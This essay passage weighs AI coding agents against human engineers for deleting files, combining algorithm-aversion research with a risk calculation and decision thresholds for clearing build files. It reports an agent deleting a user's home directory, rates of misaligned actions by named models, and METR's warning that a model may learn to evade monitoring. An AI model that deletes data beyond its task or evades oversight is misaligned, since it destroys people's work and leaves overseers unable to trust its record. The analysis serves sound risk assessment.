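The people at risk also don't all agree. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) reviews research in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed driverless cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Colleagues with files on a shared server are in a similar position to pedestrians, because they can lose data to an agent or an engineer they didn't choose. A survey of only the agent's users would leave them out.

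People may also react more strongly when the harm comes from something meant to protect them. In an experiment by Koehler and Gershoff that Shariff and colleagues describe, participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Sebastien Guillemot's agent deleted his home directory while testing a safeguard against deletions, and this research suggests people find that kind of failure especially hard to forgive.

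These results help predict whether people will use a machine. They don't show which standard would lead to the fewest losses.

### Losing confidence in a machine after an error

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) ran five experiments in which 2,367 people chose between a statistical model and a human forecaster. Three experiments involved predicting business students' success from their applications, and the other two involved ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers.

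In four of the five experiments, participants first saw the results of the model's forecasts, a person's forecasts, both, or neither; in the other, everyone saw both. They then chose whether a cash bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's. The person forecasting was the participant in four experiments and someone else in one.

People's forecasts about students had 15% to 29% more error than the model's, and their forecasts about airline passengers had 90% to 97% more. Of the 741 participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 610 (83%) saw the model do better. Even so, participants who had seen both sets were less likely to choose the model than those who had never seen it perform.

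In the first experiment, people who had seen no forecasts rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.49 for those who had seen only the model's forecasts. Seeing their own errors did not significantly reduce people's confidence in themselves. Among those who had seen the model do better, reluctance to choose it was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

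This suggests that users might abandon an agent after one bad deletion, even if engineers make more such mistakes. But it can be reasonable to lose confidence in an agent faster than in a person, because the agent's error may reveal a fault that every copy of it shares.

Later research has cast doubt on a general aversion to algorithms. People are often willing to take an algorithm's advice if they haven't seen it make mistakes. Being able to adjust the algorithm's output also seems to help. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. An agent that lets users edit its list of planned deletions might therefore be more popular, whether or not the edits make it safer.

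Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. The assumption is partly right for agents, since a model may repeat an error in later sessions until the vendor fixes it.

### A comparison: clearing old build files

Build files are the output of turning source code into a working program. They pile up on shared servers, and somebody has to delete the old ones. To compare an agent with an engineer on this job, we first have to fix the conditions:

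- The task is to delete build directories more than 30 days old, except those that a release or a running service still needs.
- The comparator is a competent engineer. Both the engineer and the agent can delete anything in the build area, including colleagues' directories, and nobody reviews their commands.
- The unit is one clean-up, meaning one request to clear the server, however many files it involves.
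- A harm is a clean-up that deletes data somebody wanted, if some of it is still missing 30 days later. Most build files are easy to recreate, but a directory may also contain the only copy of some test results.

For people, we start with the surveys of data loss, which give a range of 0.3 to 5.5 accidental deletions per 100,000 hours. The low figure is already close to a harm rate, so we leave it unchanged. To convert the high figure to a harm rate, we multiply it by 20%, the share of deletions in the Veritas survey that were unrecoverable, which gives 1.1. Allowing for a recall period of five to twenty years, instead of the ten assumed earlier, widens the range to 0.15–2.2 permanent losses per 100,000 hours.

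For agents, the high end of the range is one error in 10,000 turns. This matches the level 3 rate of 0.01% that the blogger eido-askayo (2026) quotes from OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5, if we treat it as a rate per turn. That rate is too high for this purpose because it includes behaviour other than deletion, but Sol takes level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, which has the opposite effect. OpenAI also warns that the severity levels in its July card aren't directly comparable with earlier ones. The low end, one error in a million turns, is the invented figure from the discussion of Sol.

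The table gives a central value for each input and the factor by which it could be too high or too low. For a range, the central value is the geometric mean of its two ends.

| Input | Central value | Uncertainty factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: permanent losses per 100,000 hours | 0.57 | 3.8 | Surveys, with an assumed period |
| Person: hours per clean-up | 0.5 | Fixed | Assumed |
| Person: risk in an hour of clean-up, relative to an average hour | 50 | 5 | Assumed |
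| Agent: errors per turn | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | High end from OpenAI, low end assumed |
| Agent: turns per clean-up | 2 | Fixed | Assumed |
| Agent: risk in a clean-up turn, relative to an average turn | 30 | 3 | Assumed |
| Agent: share of errors that cause permanent loss | 20% | 2 | Session logs and incident reports |
| Average size of an agent's permanent loss, relative to a person's | 1 | 3 | Assumed |

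The multiplier of 50 would be right if people spent one hour in 100 clearing files and made half their accidental deletions in that hour. Coding agents probably delete files more often than ordinary computer users, so their multiplier is smaller.

The 20% for agents lies between two figures for lasting damage, under 10% in Tang and colleagues' session logs and 40% in Zhong and colleagues' incident reports. Users can't count on the agent to repair its own errors, since the best score for reverting only the agent's own work is 0.52 in bayesiansapien's notes on GPT-5.5.

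The central estimates, per 100,000 clean-ups, are

person: 0.57 × 0.5 × 50 ≈ 14 permanent losses

agent: 1 × 2 × 30 × 0.2 = 12 permanent losses

The agent's harm rate is about 0.84 times the person's. The two rates happen to be close because of the numbers assumed, and the uncertainty around the ratio is very large.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

If the inputs are independent, it is unlikely that all of them are wrong in the same direction. Their uncertainty factors therefore combine like this:

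log F = √[(log f₁)² + (log f₂)² + …]

Here f₁, f₂ and so on are the factors in the table, and F is the factor for the result. If we also assume that each factor covers 90% of the plausible values for its input, F covers roughly 90% of the plausible values for the ratio.

For the harm rates, F is about 29, so the ratio could be between 0.03 and 24. Including the size of the losses raises F to about 35. The agent's expected loss per clean-up is then between 0.02 and 29 times the engineer's, so we can't tell from these figures which of them is safer.

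Uncertainty about the agent's error rate per turn widens the interval most, contributing 42% of the sum under the square root. If we knew that the rate was exactly 1 in 100,000, the interval would narrow to between 0.06 and 12. The assumed risk in a person's hour of clean-up contributes 21%, and the survey range 14%.

The result also depends on which human evidence is used. The first guess from human reliability analysis was 0.001 to 0.01 errors per opportunity. If each clean-up is one opportunity and a fifth of the errors cause permanent loss, people cause 20 to 200 losses per 100,000 clean-ups, with a central value of 63 instead of 14. The ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.19, making the agent look more than four times as good although its own loss rate is unchanged.

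Counting wrong deletions directly would help far more than improving the assumptions. At the central values, and if a fifth of people's errors also cause permanent loss, observing 30 wrong deletions on each side would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 clean-ups per side. With those counts, and allowing a factor of two for each side's recovery share, F would fall from about 35 to about 5.

### What would change the decision

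A team can sometimes decide whether to use the agent without knowing the ratio. Assume the agent saves $40 of an engineer's time per clean-up and a permanent loss costs $20,000. The agent is worth using if it causes fewer than 200 more losses per 100,000 clean-ups than the engineer, because $40/$20,000 equals 200/100,000. The agent's estimated range is about 0.9 to 169 per 100,000, so even the high end stays below that limit.

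If a loss costs $200,000, the agent can cause only 20 more losses per 100,000 clean-ups than the engineer. The engineer causes 14, so the limit is about 34. That is well inside the agent's range, so the team now needs a trial. By the rule of three, about 9,000 clean-ups with no permanent loss would put the agent below the limit, though the team would need more if the clean-ups closely resembled one another. An agent with a rate right at the limit would have only a 5% chance of causing a permanent loss in its first 150 clean-ups, so a loss that early would be a good reason to stop.

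Taking a snapshot before every clean-up and keeping it for 30 days might settle the question more easily. If we assume that snapshots would prevent nine in ten permanent losses, the high end of the agent's range would fall from 169 to 17, below the new limit of about 21.

A team could instead require the agent to cause losses at no more than a tenth of the engineer's rate. Without the snapshots, the team would have to show that the agent's rate is below 1.4 per 100,000 clean-ups, which would take more than 200,000 clean-ups without a loss.

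### Figures that others would need

To let others repeat this calculation without so many assumptions, a developer or employer would have to publish, for both agents and people:

1. The number of clean-ups and deletion commands under each permission setting.
2. The number of confirmed wrong deletions, how many were unrequested, and how the investigators found them. This should include the results of checking a random sample of ordinary deletions.
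3. The number of wrong deletions that somebody reversed, how long it took and which backups were available.
4. The size of each remaining loss after 30 days.
5. The number of proposed deletions that a reviewer approved or refused, and how many of the approved ones were wrong.
6. The model version, agent software and instructions, or the experience and working conditions of the people.
7. The number of sessions that shared a server, a customer or a software version, so that readers can allow for shared faults.

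Raw counts are more useful than ratios. OpenAI reports that in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the newer GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour as Sol. A fall from 200 flags to 100 would be strong evidence of improvement, but a fall from four to two could easily be chance.

Outsiders would also need a way to check the counts. METR (2026), which received information from OpenAI about internal incidents involving Sol, warns that a future model with fewer recorded problems may just have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.
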